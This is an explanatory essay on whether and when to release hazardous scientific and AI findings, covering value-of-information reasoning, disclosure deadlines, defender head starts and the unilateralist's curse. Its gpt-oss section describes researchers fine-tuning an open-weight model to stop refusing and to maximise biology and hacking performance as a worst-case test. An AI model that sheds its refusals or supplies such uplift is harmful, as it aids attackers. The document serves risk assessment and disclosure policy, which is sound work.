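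Honest regulators also have a reason to overestimate harm. The public will blame them if research they allowed leads to an attack, but will seldom thank them for a cure that arrives years later. Suppose a project would, on average, save 2,500 lives and cause 1,000 deaths. A regulator who halves the benefit and doubles the harm will calculate a net loss of 750 lives and stop a project that should go ahead. Researchers who cannot predict such decisions may avoid harmless topics too.

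Evans and colleagues base their argument for this bias on regulators' incentives rather than past decisions, and they acknowledge that governments have so far regulated dual-use research lightly. They also note that scientists and publishers have the opposite incentive, because careers and profits depend on publication. The NSABB unanimously supported publishing a 2005 paper on the reconstructed 1918 flu virus, but the editor of *Science* said he would have published it even if the board had voted against it.

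Their institutional remedy has two parts. The first is a separation of powers, so that the people who assess research are independent of politicians and of agencies with a stake in the answer. The NSABB does not meet this standard, because the National Institutes of Health coordinates the board, influences its membership, and funds some of the research in question. This conflict of interest could make the board too lenient rather than too strict, so independence would help with bias in either direction.

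The second part is a higher standard of review for more intrusive restrictions, modelled on US free-speech law. Before suppressing a paper, officials would have to show that the restriction serves a compelling interest, is narrowly tailored to it, and is the least restrictive means available. Evans and colleagues cite a case in which temporarily withholding one detail was enough. Researchers who reported a new strain of botulinum toxin in 2014 withheld its genetic sequence while no effective antitoxin was known, and published it in 2015 after finding that an existing one worked.

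They would also limit which harms officials may cite. Drawing on the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, they argue that people who see themselves as free and equal could accept a ban on bomb-making instructions, but not a ban on political ideas that might persuade someone to become violent. Under this test, officials could cite the danger of a pandemic but not the political inconvenience of climate data, which US officials tried to suppress in 2003.

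These safeguards address the incentives and the abuse of power, but they do not provide the missing probabilities. Officials still have to judge whether a danger is serious enough and whether a milder restriction would work. The safeguards also apply only to governments, so a company that withholds its own finding faces no such review, even though fear of liability can bias its judgment in the same way.

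Evans and colleagues argue that even partial containment may be worthwhile when the danger is catastrophic, in response to critics who say censorship rarely works now that anyone can publish online. Their argument also depends on expected value. In Douglas's example, a restriction that reduces the chance of an attack from 5% to 4% saves 1,000 lives on average. On those grounds, it is worth imposing only if the lower chance of a vaccine leads to fewer than 1,000 deaths on average.

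## When is it worth learning more before deciding?

When an estimate lies near the break-even point, a holder can investigate further before choosing. More information is valuable to that choice only if it could change it. A scientist who would withhold her paper whatever a study found has no reason to wait for the study before deciding, even if she would learn a lot about the danger from it.

### The value of a certain answer

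The method grew out of questions about sampling, such as how many items a buyer should inspect before accepting a shipment. In 1961 Raiffa and Schlaifer developed techniques for applying subjective probabilities to such questions in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*. The engineer Ronald Howard added in *Information Value Theory* (1966) that probabilities alone cannot show how much an uncertainty matters, because that also depends on what is at stake. Analysts in health care and conservation now use the method too.

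The simplest case is perfect information, an answer that is certain to be right:

Value of perfect information = E[max *V*(*a*, *s*)] − max E[*V*(*a*, *s*)]

*V*(*a*, *s*) is the value of option *a* when the true state of the world is *s*. "Max" gives the highest value among the options, and E averages over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities. The term to the left of the minus sign is the expected value if the holder learns the state before choosing, and the term to the right is the best expected value she can get by choosing without knowing it.

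Douglas's flu example put the probability of an attack at 5%. In a hypothetical extension that is not Douglas's own, the scientist thinks the true figure is either 1%, because only a few specialists could use her method, or 9%, because many amateurs could, and she considers the two equally likely. The average is still 5%, so publishing still has an expected value of −2,500 lives. That value would be +1,500 if the true figure were 1% and −6,500 if it were 9%, while the value of withholding is zero in both cases.

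If she could find out which figure is right, she would publish in the 1% case and withhold in the 9% case. Her average gain would be 0.5 × 1,500 + 0.5 × 0 = 750 lives. Without the answer, she would withhold and gain nothing, so perfect information is worth 750 lives.

No real study can be worth more than that, so if the delay from even the fastest study would lead to more than 750 deaths, she doesn't need to design one.

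The same calculation shows which unknown to investigate. Suppose she is also unsure whether the chance of a vaccine is 30% or 70%. With the attack probability at its average of 5%, publishing would lose 3,500 lives if the vaccine chance is 30% and 1,500 if it is 70%. She would withhold either way, so learning only the vaccine figure is worth nothing, and she should study the attackers instead.

### Studies that can be wrong

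For an imperfect study, the holder has to consider each result *x* that it might produce:

Value of the study = E[max E(*V*(*a*, *s*) given *x*)] − max E[*V*(*a*, *s*)]

For each possible result of a study, the decision-maker updates her probabilities and picks the option that now has the highest expected value. She averages those expected values, weighted by how likely each result is, and subtracts the expected value of the best option without the study.

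Suppose a study tests whether amateurs could use the method, and gives the right answer 80% of the time whichever answer is true. A reassuring result would raise her confidence that the danger is low (the 1% figure) from 50% to 80%. Publishing would then be worth 0.8 × 1,500 − 0.2 × 6,500 = −100 lives, so she would still withhold. She would also withhold after an alarming result. The study is therefore worth nothing for this decision, because neither result would change it.

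| Accuracy of the study | Value of publishing after a reassuring result | Value of the study in lives |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | −100 | 0 |
| 81.25% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 700 | 350 |
| 100% | 1,500 | 750 |

The threshold is 81.25% accuracy because at that point the chance of saving 1,500 lives balances the chance of losing 6,500. At 90% accuracy, a reassuring result is worth 700 lives on average, but it comes up only half the time, so the study is worth 350. Each percentage point of accuracy above the threshold adds 40 lives to the study's value. An 80% accurate study falls below the threshold, so it is worth running only if its accuracy can be improved.

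A study's value also depends on which kind of error it makes, not just on its overall accuracy. A study that raises a false alarm in 20% of the safe cases but never misses a real danger is worth 600 lives, while one that misses 20% of the real dangers but never raises a false alarm is worth only 100. The second is worth less because false reassurance leads the scientist to publish something deadly, whereas a false alarm makes her give up some of the benefit of publishing.

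A good intermediate option can remove the need for a study. The private report to vaccine developers, which has a 40% chance of leading to a vaccine and carries one-fifth of the attack risk, is worth 1,800 lives if the danger is low and 200 if it is high. It is better than publishing or withholding in both cases, so even perfect information about the danger would not change her choice. Before commissioning research, a holder should check whether a narrower release would be acceptable whatever the research found.

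### The cost and value of waiting

A study takes time, so the holder has to reduce its value by the expected loss from the delay. Suppose the 90% study takes a year, and a year's delay loses a tenth of the vaccine's expected benefit, or 250 lives. She loses this only if she ends up publishing, which happens half the time, so the study's value falls from 350 lives to 225. If the delay lost 700 lives or more, the study would be worth nothing.

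Waiting can also have value when release is irreversible. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, first made this argument about developing wilderness. If a society builds on a valley and later learns how valuable it was, it cannot restore the valley. Preserving the valley keeps the option to build later, and this makes preservation worth more when people expect to learn more about the valley's value.

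Economists call this extra worth quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only when the outcome is uncertain, the decision can't be reversed and there is an opportunity to learn.

In the flu example, suppose the scientist is now 90% confident that the attack probability is 1% rather than 9%. Publishing today would save an expected 0.9 × 1,500 − 0.1 × 6,500 = 700 lives, which is better than never publishing. But suppose she will learn the true probability in a year, and that publishing then would again save 250 fewer lives than publishing today. If she waits and publishes only if the probability is 1%, she saves an expected 0.9 × 1,250 = 1,125 lives, so she should wait. She would have much less reason to wait if she could publish now and make readers forget the paper if the danger turned out to be high.

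The option value differs from the gain from waiting. If she waited but learned nothing, she would publish a year late and save 450 lives. Learning raises the value of waiting from 450 to 1,125 lives, so the option value is 675. But waiting saves only 425 more lives than publishing today. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows that option value is distinct from the value of information in the overall decision, although one sets a bound on the other. He also shows that some of the conclusions change when people can choose how much to develop, instead of choosing between all and nothing. Releases also come in degrees, so the two-option result may not hold for them.

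Arrow and Fisher's result also depends on their assumption that information about the consequences would arrive with time, whether or not development went ahead (Hanemann 1985, *Quasi-Option Value*). Some of what a holder wants to know arrives this way. For example, she will learn whether a vendor has finished a patch by waiting for the vendor to announce it.

Some facts stay hidden until someone looks for them. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) calls learning such facts discovery, and distinguishes it from foreknowledge, which is knowing early what will become evident anyway, such as next year's weather. Finding out whether amateurs could follow a dangerous method requires discovery. Someone who holds the finding and only waits may know no more about this in a year than she does today. To learn more, she has to pay for a study, or release part of the finding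 and watch what people do with it. If she can do neither, waiting has no option value.

Irreversibility can also be a reason to avoid a hasty warning or a reason not to wait. The OECD notes that people often cannot recover the cost of specialised investments, such as fishing fleets. If a company announces that an encryption method is weak, people who use the method may spend heavily on replacing it and be unable to recover the money if the weakness proves minor. But if the weakness is serious and the company delays the announcement, an attacker who copies users' data in the meantime will keep it.

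### Can free information do harm?

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers a lone decision-maker's expected value. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had already sketched a version of the argument in an unpublished note, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another early version in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

Whatever the new information shows, the decision-maker can still choose the option she would have chosen without it. Averaged over all possible results, that option has the same expected value as before. She will switch only when a result makes another option look better, so on average she does at least as well, and strictly better if some result would make her switch. No result of the 80% study would have made her switch, so its value was zero, the lowest possible.

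Wheeler lists the proof's assumptions in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*. Getting the information takes no money, time or other resources, the decision-maker's preferences stay the same, she updates her probabilities correctly, and she is sure she will then choose the option with the highest expected value. She must also have precise probabilities, which few people have for attacks that have never happened.

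Wheeler gives himself as an example of someone with imprecise beliefs. He would pay up to €10 for a ticket that pays €100 if Germany wins the next World Cup, but he would not sell it for less than €90. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem fails for people with beliefs like these under plausible decision rules.

One reason not to learn more is that new evidence can widen a range of probabilities instead of narrowing it. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and hides it. You have no idea whether a certain terrorist group exists, so your probability for that ranges from 0 to 100%. A reliable informant then tells you that the coin landed heads if and only if the group exists. Your probability of heads was exactly 50%, but now it also ranges from 0 to 100%. The same would have happened if the informant had said "tails" instead of "heads". If you had to bet on the coin, you might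 reasonably prefer not to hear from the informant.

A holder who can only say that the probability of an attack is "between 1% and 9%" cannot cite Good's theorem as proof that another study will help, but this is not a reason to avoid evidence.

The theorem also fails when other people react to what someone knows. Wheeler describes a game by the economist Martin Osborne in which two players face one of two equally likely situations. If neither knows which it is, their best choices give each of them a payoff of 2. If the second player learns the situation and the first player knows that she has, he expects her to choose a move that would leave him with nothing if he played as before. He therefore chooses a safe move that gives him 1, and she gets at most 1.5. She would be better off not knowing, and promising to ignore what she knows wouldn't help, because he has no reason to believe her.

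A company that has found a way to break a competitor's product could be in her position. The competitor might stop sharing security reports, even if the company never meant to use the attack.

### Who gains when everyone learns

Hirshleifer's 1971 paper explains why information can be valuable to its owner but worthless or even harmful to the public. In its numerical example, each person will have 200 units of corn if the harvest is good and 80 if it is bad, and people can trade claims on either harvest in advance. Someone who secretly learns that the harvest will be good can sell his claims on the bad one, which only he knows are worthless, and end up with 333 units. His gain comes at other people's expense, because his knowledge doesn't produce any more corn. If everyone learns the same thing, prices adjust at once and each person still has 200.

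Public information can even make people worse off. If one farmer's land does well in wet years and another's does well in dry years, both would gladly agree to share their harvests before they know the weather. But if an accurate forecast comes out first, the lucky farmer has no reason to sign. Hirshleifer shows that such a community of cautious people would pay an informed outsider not to reveal the truth before they had traded.

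This changes once people can do something useful with the information. If the farmers can still choose what to plant, the forecast helps both of them grow more, and that gain may exceed the loss of insurance. *The Two Faces of Information* analyses this trade-off and finds conditions under which public information is undesirable even though it is free and precise.

The useful response to a hazardous finding is usually a defence. A report naming hospitals whose systems an attacker could break into may do a great deal of good if the hospitals can fix the flaw. If they cannot, it mainly helps insurers decide whom to refuse and criminals decide whom to attack. Whoever holds the finding should therefore estimate what defenders will do after a release, and not assume that knowing more will help them.

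Hirshleifer also gives a reason to distrust the holder's motives. Someone with secret knowledge can bet in the market and then has an incentive to publicise what they know. The discoverer of a weakness in a cryptocurrency, for instance, could bet on a fall in its price before publishing. The release might still be good for the public, but the discoverer's profit is no evidence of that. The value-of-information calculation has to count benefits to everyone the decision affects.

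### When the study is itself a hazard

Researchers may have to make a result more dangerous to find out how dangerous it is, for example by building a working attack or discovering which obstacles an attacker would need to overcome. Lewis and colleagues regard information that clarifies a hazard as very valuable, since underestimating a danger usually does more harm than overestimating it. But they also want researchers to predict which work will create hazards before they do it, because a public dispute over whether to suppress a finished result draws attention to that result.

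A holder can include this risk in the calculation. In the earlier example, with equal odds of a 1% or 9% attack probability, a 90% accurate study is worth 350 lives before subtracting any harm from delay. Involving more people might leak the finding. If a leak had the same consequences as publishing, it would mean a loss of 2,500 lives on average, and the study would be worth doing only if the chance of a leak were below about 12%. If the study also produced a working attack whose leak would mean a loss of 10,000 lives, the limit would be about 3.4%.

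Researchers can reduce this risk by learning only what the decision requires. The scientist needs to know whether the probability of an attack exceeds the break-even point of 2.5%, but not how to carry one out most efficiently.

### Botulinum toxin H

Evans and colleagues cite the botulinum toxin case as a narrow and temporary restriction. In 2013, two papers argued that the toxin's genetic sequence differed substantially from those of the seven known types, and that the antitoxins for those types did not neutralise it. The journal let the researchers withhold the sequence because no antitoxin existed.

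Lewis and colleagues are more critical than Evans and colleagues, arguing that secrecy severely limited how many research groups could work on a countermeasure and so may have increased the risk it was meant to reduce. When other laboratories eventually received samples of the bacterium, their tests contradicted both claims.

The unknown with the highest value of information was whether any existing antitoxin worked. If one did, the journal's stated reason for secrecy would no longer apply. The holders could have kept the sequence out of the database and still sent samples to several qualified, independent laboratories at once to test this. Lewis and colleagues do not estimate the delay, so it is unclear how much sooner this would have exposed the mistake.

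The case also shows the danger of leaving the investigation to the discoverers. Lewis and colleagues quote a commentary that calls it unethical to impede competing researchers for personal, professional or commercial reasons. Whatever the motives were here, restricting a finding because it is alarming also restricts the evidence that could show the alarm is mistaken, so such a restriction should require an independent check.

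### OpenAI's worst-case test

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and retrain the model privately. A developer cannot recall the weights or monitor how people use them, so it was worth gathering more information before the release.

Most developers had tested whether their open models refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI point out that we can learn little from such tests about a model that an attacker has altered. They therefore retrained the larger model as an attacker might, so that it would stop refusing and perform as well as possible on biology and hacking tasks. They assumed an adversary with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without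 the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives two questions that the tests were meant to answer. The first was whether an adversary could raise the model to "High" capability, which in biology would mean giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded from the results that the retrained model did not reach that level in biology or cybersecurity. The second question, about marginal harm, was whether release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. On most of the tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

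Retraining substantially improved the model's biology scores, partly because the model stopped refusing, but the model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It was significantly better than the other open models on one new test of laboratory troubleshooting. Retraining made little difference in hacking. Overall, the retrained model performed below OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below the High level. Wallace and colleagues conclude that release might add a small amount of biological capability, and say the findings contributed to the decision to go ahead.

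The study could have been wrong in two opposite directions. The team might have failed to bring out the model's full abilities because its training data were limited and its tools were simple. That would make the model look safer than it is, which is the more harmful error in the flu example. The team also did not retrain the competing open models, so it underestimated their worst-case abilities. That would make gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which strengthens the finding that release added little. The evidence about marginal harm is therefore somewhat better than the evidence about how dangerous the model could become.

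The value of the study also depends on whether a bad result would have stopped the release. Wallace and colleagues describe the final judgment as holistic, based also on possible threats and safeguards. An outsider cannot tell from this which scores would have changed the decision. Developers could make such studies easier to assess by writing down beforehand what they would do after each result.

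The tests created a new hazard, a model trained to be as harmful as possible. OpenAI kept the model's weights private and described the training only in general terms. Wallace and colleagues judged that the benefits of being transparent outweighed the help this description might give an attacker. Other developers could learn from the approach, but they would need their own expertise and computing power to repeat it.

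The results show what the team could achieve with 2025 methods, but the weights will remain available to people who later have better methods. Wallace and colleagues also warn against judging each release only by what it adds. A series of open models, each slightly more capable than the last, could bring dangerous abilities within everyone's reach without any single release appearing to matter.

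## What changes when others may discover or publish the same finding?

Keeping a finding secret achieves less if others are likely to discover it too. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what determines whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. The paper came after OpenAI delayed the full release of its text generator GPT-2, which OpenAI called an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. One critic, a student who built a version of GPT-2 with another student, pointed out that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a software flaw.

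### Who gains from publication

An attacker gains nothing from a paper if he would have made the discovery himself or heard about it from another attacker, or if he cannot understand or apply it. Publication therefore helps attackers most when they are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it. Who falls in this zone depends on what the holder releases. A new idea mainly helps strong research groups that narrowly missed it, while working code helps less skilled people.

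The same tests apply to defenders, who also need a remedy that works and that people will adopt. Software flaws tend to meet both conditions. A vendor can often write a patch in weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs update themselves. Attackers are also fairly likely to find a software flaw on their own, so keeping it secret offers less protection.

In other fields, publishing a finding does less to help defenders. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. A paper on uranium enrichment helps a country build a bomb without helping its neighbour protect itself.

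Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that AI research resembles research on software flaws, because AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising colleagues by voice, which no vendor can patch. Detecting fake voices would help, but it might require monitoring everyone's calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade a detector. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication harms security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

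Their warning fits some hazardous AI findings better than others. When an AI model finds a flaw in a web browser, the lessons of software disclosure apply directly, because the finding is a software flaw. They apply much less to a method for removing a chatbot's safeguards or to a measurement of how much the chatbot helps a poisoner. The fit depends on whether defenders have a remedy and how fast they can install it, regardless of whether a person or an AI made the discovery.

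Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common argument that a rival's forthcoming paper is a reason to publish, although it could count as one in the expected-value calculation. They would leave rival researchers out of the decision and ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If five laboratories each publish because another probably will, the finding becomes public even though all five would have preferred to withhold it.

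This argument is persuasive when the rivals are reasoning in the same way and might agree to wait. It is less persuasive when a rival has already submitted a paper and will not withdraw it, because a holder who ignores that fact will misjudge what her silence can achieve. She should take into account discoveries she cannot influence and try to talk to the people whose decisions she can influence.

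### How long a deadline should be

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models how long a public-interest body should keep a reported software flaw secret. The body sets a protected period, during which it tells only the vendor, and the vendor then decides when to release a patch. Patching faster costs the vendor more, and the vendor bears only part of the harm to users, so it typically patches later than is best for society. A deadline makes delay more expensive for the vendor, because attackers will learn of the flaw when the period ends.

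To take invented figures, suppose a flaw causes losses of $10,000 a day while it is secret, because some attackers may find it themselves, and $100,000 a day once it is public but unpatched. The vendor bears a quarter of these losses. Developing a patch in 90 days costs $225,000, and each halving of that time doubles the cost.

| Deadline | Patch released | Cost of patch | Losses from attacks | Total |
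|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 90 | $225,000 | $900,000 | $1,125,000 |
| 45 days | Day 45 | $450,000 | $450,000 | $900,000 |
| 20 days | Day 28 | $712,000 | $1,046,000 | $1,758,000 |
| Immediate publication | Day 28 | $712,000 | $2,846,000 | $3,558,000 |

With no deadline, the vendor takes 90 days because it ignores three-quarters of the losses. With a 45-day deadline, it finishes on the last day, since each day past the deadline would cost it $25,000 and save it at most $10,000. A 20-day deadline is too short, because the vendor finds it cheaper to finish about eight days late than to work faster, and attackers can use the flaw during those days.

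If AI made it easier for attackers to find the flaw, silence would be less valuable. For example, if losses while the flaw is secret rose to $40,000 a day, the best deadline would fall from 45 days to about 28. Anthropic's planned change from 90 days to 30 or 45 is in the direction the model predicts.

Arora and colleagues add that a longer protected period does not always lead to a better patch, and that the deadline should be shorter when some users can protect themselves with a workaround. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* adds a hacker who must spend effort to search for flaws, and concludes that disclosure can be the best policy only when searching takes little effort. If it takes a lot, disclosure may reveal a flaw the hacker would never have looked for.

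*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) names three conditions for a protected period to work. Attackers must not already know the flaw, the vendor must patch it before anyone else discovers it, and users must install the patch before attackers can work backwards from it to an attack. The paper argues that AI threatens all three conditions, and that the time needed to turn a patch into an attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours.

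Attackers do not yet seem to be exploiting flaws much sooner. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI's role in finding software flaws, found that among flaws added to a list of exploited vulnerabilities within 90 days of publication, the median delay was between two and five days in every year from 2022 to mid-2026. This is compatible with what AI can do in tests, because the delay was already short and most attackers may not be doing the same.

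### Whom a delay holds back

Withholding a finding delays some people more than others. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this for a laboratory deciding whether to release an AI model's weights. The laboratory can keep control of access, give selected defenders a head start before public release, publish the weights with safeguards, or publish them with few restrictions.

If the laboratory withholds the weights, others may still build an adequate substitute, steal one, or download one from a foreign competitor. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries (such as a state agency or an organised criminal group) and defenders each obtain a substitute at a constant rate. His baseline rates are 0.95 a year for these adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of 1/0.95 = 1.05 years and 1/0.70 = 1.43 years. Adversaries are faster in this baseline because many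 defenders have little money and cannot steal what they need.

If substitutes arrive at a constant rate *r*, the chance that a group still has none after *t* years is exp(−*rt*). After one year, this chance is exp(−0.95) = 0.39 for adversaries and exp(−0.70) = 0.50 for defenders. Immediate release would have given everyone the capability. If full capability counts as 1, release therefore adds 0.39 to the adversaries' expected capability at one year and 0.50 to the defenders'.

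This does not show that release is better. If the capability is more than about 1.28 times as useful to adversaries as to defenders, release helps adversaries more even at these rates. The calculation also leaves out opportunistic attackers, such as petty criminals, who would hardly ever obtain a substitute on their own, so release gives them almost the whole capability.

Suppose full capability would let defenders save 1,000 lives and let sophisticated adversaries kill 1,000 people. Release then saves about 497 lives and causes 387 deaths, a net gain of 110 lives. If opportunistic attackers would kill another 200 people, release instead causes a net loss of 90 lives. Any permanent harm from being unable to recall the weights would add to this loss.

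Defenders may also obtain substitutes faster than adversaries do. In one of Commey's examples, defenders obtain them at a rate of 1.5 a year and adversaries at 0.2. After a year, release adds 0.82 to the adversaries and only 0.22 to the defenders.

Commey's full model includes misuse, the wider benefits of access and irreversible losses. In the baseline case, the best policy is to give defenders a head start of 1.72 years, which does slightly better than immediate release with safeguards. He warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum he allowed.

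He also tried 2,048 combinations of inputs. Immediate release with safeguards ranked first in 44% of them, a defender-first window in 31%, controlled access in 18% and release with few restrictions in 7%. These percentages depend on which inputs he chose to try, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access ranked first 8% of the time when he narrowed the input ranges and 32% when he widened them.

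Commey did not estimate the rates or the other welfare inputs from data, and he lists the main ones as unmeasured. The model is therefore more useful for working out what to ask than for choosing a policy. A holder who claims that secrecy gains time should be able to say which groups it will delay and for how long.

Only part of the model applies to a finding. The adversaries' rate becomes the speed at which they would discover, steal or hear about the result. Opportunistic attackers and the defender-first window also apply. Built-in safeguards do not, because a written method cannot be made to refuse requests. Holders also have to disclose most findings before others can use them, whereas a company can keep a model on its own computers and still let people use it.

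A finding can also become less hazardous over time. Knowing about a software flaw is of little use once users have patched it, whereas a downloaded model can keep finding new flaws. But attackers may discover the flaw by comparing the patched program with the old version, so users who install the patch late can be worse off than before its release.

### Will a defender-first window work?

Selected defenders get an exclusive head start only if they finish deploying their protection before adversaries obtain the finding and before it becomes public. Commey derives the chance of this from the defenders' deployment rate *m*, the adversaries' rate *s* and the window's length in years, *t*.

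The chance that defenders finish in a very short interval d*u* at time *u* is *m* exp(−*mu*) d*u*. The chance that adversaries still lack the finding at that time is exp(−*su*). If the two are independent, we can multiply them and add up the results over the whole window:

Chance of success = ∫₀ᵗ *m* exp(−*mu*) exp(−*su*) d*u* = *m*/(*m* + *s*) × (1 − exp(−(*m* + *s*)*t*))

The fraction *m*/(*m* + *s*) is the chance that defenders would finish first if the window never closed. The other factor is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

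Suppose defenders need six months on average, so *m* = 2, and the adversaries' rate is 0.95. A six-month window succeeds with probability 0.68 × 0.77, or about 52%. There is a 25% chance that adversaries get the finding first, and a 23% chance that neither side is ready when it becomes public.

| Change to the example | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 52% |
| Adversaries half as fast | 57% |
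| Window twice as long | 64% |
| Window with no end | 68% |
| Defenders twice as fast | 74% |

Helping defenders work twice as fast is worth more than extending the embargo indefinitely. Someone holding a finding and negotiating the length of its embargo might do better to test patches or pay overstretched maintainers.

A rate of 2 is realistic for some software but not for all. Under the model's assumptions, half of the defenders would finish within about 127 days at that rate. *SoK* reports that in the latest quarter vendors took a median of 148 days to fix flaws that researchers reported through the Zero Day Initiative, though this covers only 28 fixes. That median implies a rate of about 1.7 and a 47% chance of success. Google fixed Chrome flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 36 to 45 days in 2026. At 45 days, the rate would be 5.6 and the chance of success 82%. Both estimates are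 too high, because users still have to install a fix after the vendor releases it.

The rate may also fall as findings accumulate. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) treats a company's repair team as a queue. If AI finds flaws faster than the team can fix them, the backlog grows, the team gets worse at deciding what is urgent, and attackers have longer to strike. A window in which defenders receive thousands of flaws at once could therefore protect them less than one in which they receive the most serious flaws first.

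Commey's formula also ignores leaks from the selected defenders. Suppose the holder tells 50 organisations and each has a 1% chance a year of leaking. The adversaries' rate rises by about 0.5, which lowers the chance of success from 52% to 48%. That reduction may be worth accepting to protect 50 organisations instead of five, but the leaks would also expose everyone outside the group.

Landolt and colleagues are more optimistic about head starts. In their model, a laboratory chooses when to give a new AI model to a defender and an attacker, who then race to fix or exploit each flaw. The defender has to detect the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while the attacker can strike as soon as an attack works. Giving the defender the better model first helps across the whole range of estimates they tried, whereas giving it to both sides at once does not help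 the defender and can make things worse.

However, Landolt and colleagues assume that the attacker has only an older model until the public release. In Commey's model, adversaries can obtain a substitute before then, so a head start does not always win. Landolt and colleagues also took their estimates of each side's capabilities from a panel of language models, so their result is only as reliable as those guesses.

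Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied the head start Anthropic gave a group of large American firms with Claude Mythos Preview. Compared with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which could not get the model, these firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%.

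That share fell largely because the firms disclosed many more flaws, while the number of exploited flaws did not change. Mosk's results therefore suggest that the extra disclosures did not lead to extra attacks, but they do not suggest that attacks became rarer. He also could not see whether users installed the patches.

The head start had an unplanned benefit for some firms outside the programme, because independent researchers without the model turned to software it had not been used on. Those who had worked only on the selected firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws there afterwards, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software.

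### When several people hold the finding

In Commey's framework, one laboratory decides alone whether to release a finding. But several groups may hold the same finding at once, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with some of their cryptographic results in 2026. Any one of them can then make it public, even if the others would withhold it.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when several people hold the same finding and each can publish it alone, it is released too often, even if they all want what is best for the world. Each holder estimates the value of publishing, with some random error, and publishes if the estimate is positive. If publishing would do harm, one holder who is too optimistic is enough for the finding to be released.

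If *N* holders should all withhold a finding, and each independently publishes it by mistake with probability *p*, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With five holders and a 10% chance of error each, it is 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%. With ten holders it is 65%, and with twenty it is 88%. The risk rises even if every holder is equally careful, because one mistake is enough to release the finding.

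Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided to keep the secret. Then staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. The governments' caution could not prevent this, though whether the staff were right is still open to argument.

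### Testing the remedies

When holders of a finding know about each other, a natural first step is to share their evidence and reasons and try to agree on whether to release it. Often they do not know about each other, and asking around may reveal the finding. People can also disagree after seeing the same evidence.

A holder who cannot talk to the others can require a higher estimated value before publishing. Experienced bidders at auctions bid less than they think the prize is worth, because the highest bidder has probably overestimated it. Likewise, a holder should ask what the finding is probably worth if she is the only one who wants to publish it.

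Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, calculate how much higher the threshold should be. They choose the threshold *T* that maximises the average of

*V* × (1 − (1 − *F*(*V* − *T*))^*N*)

over the possible true values *V*, where *F*(*V* − *T*) is the chance that one holder's estimate exceeds the threshold. In their example, true values vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and so do the errors in the estimates. The best threshold is then 0.54 for two holders and 1 for four, compared with zero for someone who is alone.

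Raising the threshold for publication works well if every holder does it. Suppose four holders have a finding whose true value is −1. If each publishes whenever her estimate is positive, the chance of release is about 50%. If all four use a threshold of 1, it falls to 9%, but a finding worth +1 would then stay secret about 6% of the time instead of almost never. If only one of the four raises her threshold, the chance that the harmful finding is released is still 42%. Choosing the threshold also requires guessing the number of holders, and a sole holder who assumes there are three others will withhold many useful findings.

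Holders can also agree to follow one shared decision. In the five-holder example, even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest holder decide, would lower the chance of a mistaken release from 41% to 10%. A majority vote would lower it to 0.9%, because at least three holders would have to be wrong at once.

The vote does so well only because the example assumes that the holders' mistakes are independent. Real holders may make the same mistakes because they have read the same papers or asked the same AI system for advice. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) measured this problem in three language models that judged how prediction markets should pay out. Each was right about 82% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, a majority vote would have raised accuracy by about nine percentage points, but it raised it by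 only one.

Suppose half of each holder's 10% chance of error comes from a misconception that all five share. A majority vote would then be wrong 5.1% of the time, almost six times as often as if their errors were independent. The chance of a mistaken release without a vote would fall from 41% to about 28%, because the mistakes tend to happen together. Voting still helps, but by much less. Adding someone with different training and sources may help more than adding another expert from the same circle.

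It is also unclear who should vote. A vote among the people able to publish leaves out everyone else whom publication would affect. It also leaves out researchers who could have made the discovery but thought the work too dangerous to attempt, which biases the result towards publication. A holder who intends to publish regardless of the result has little claim to a vote.

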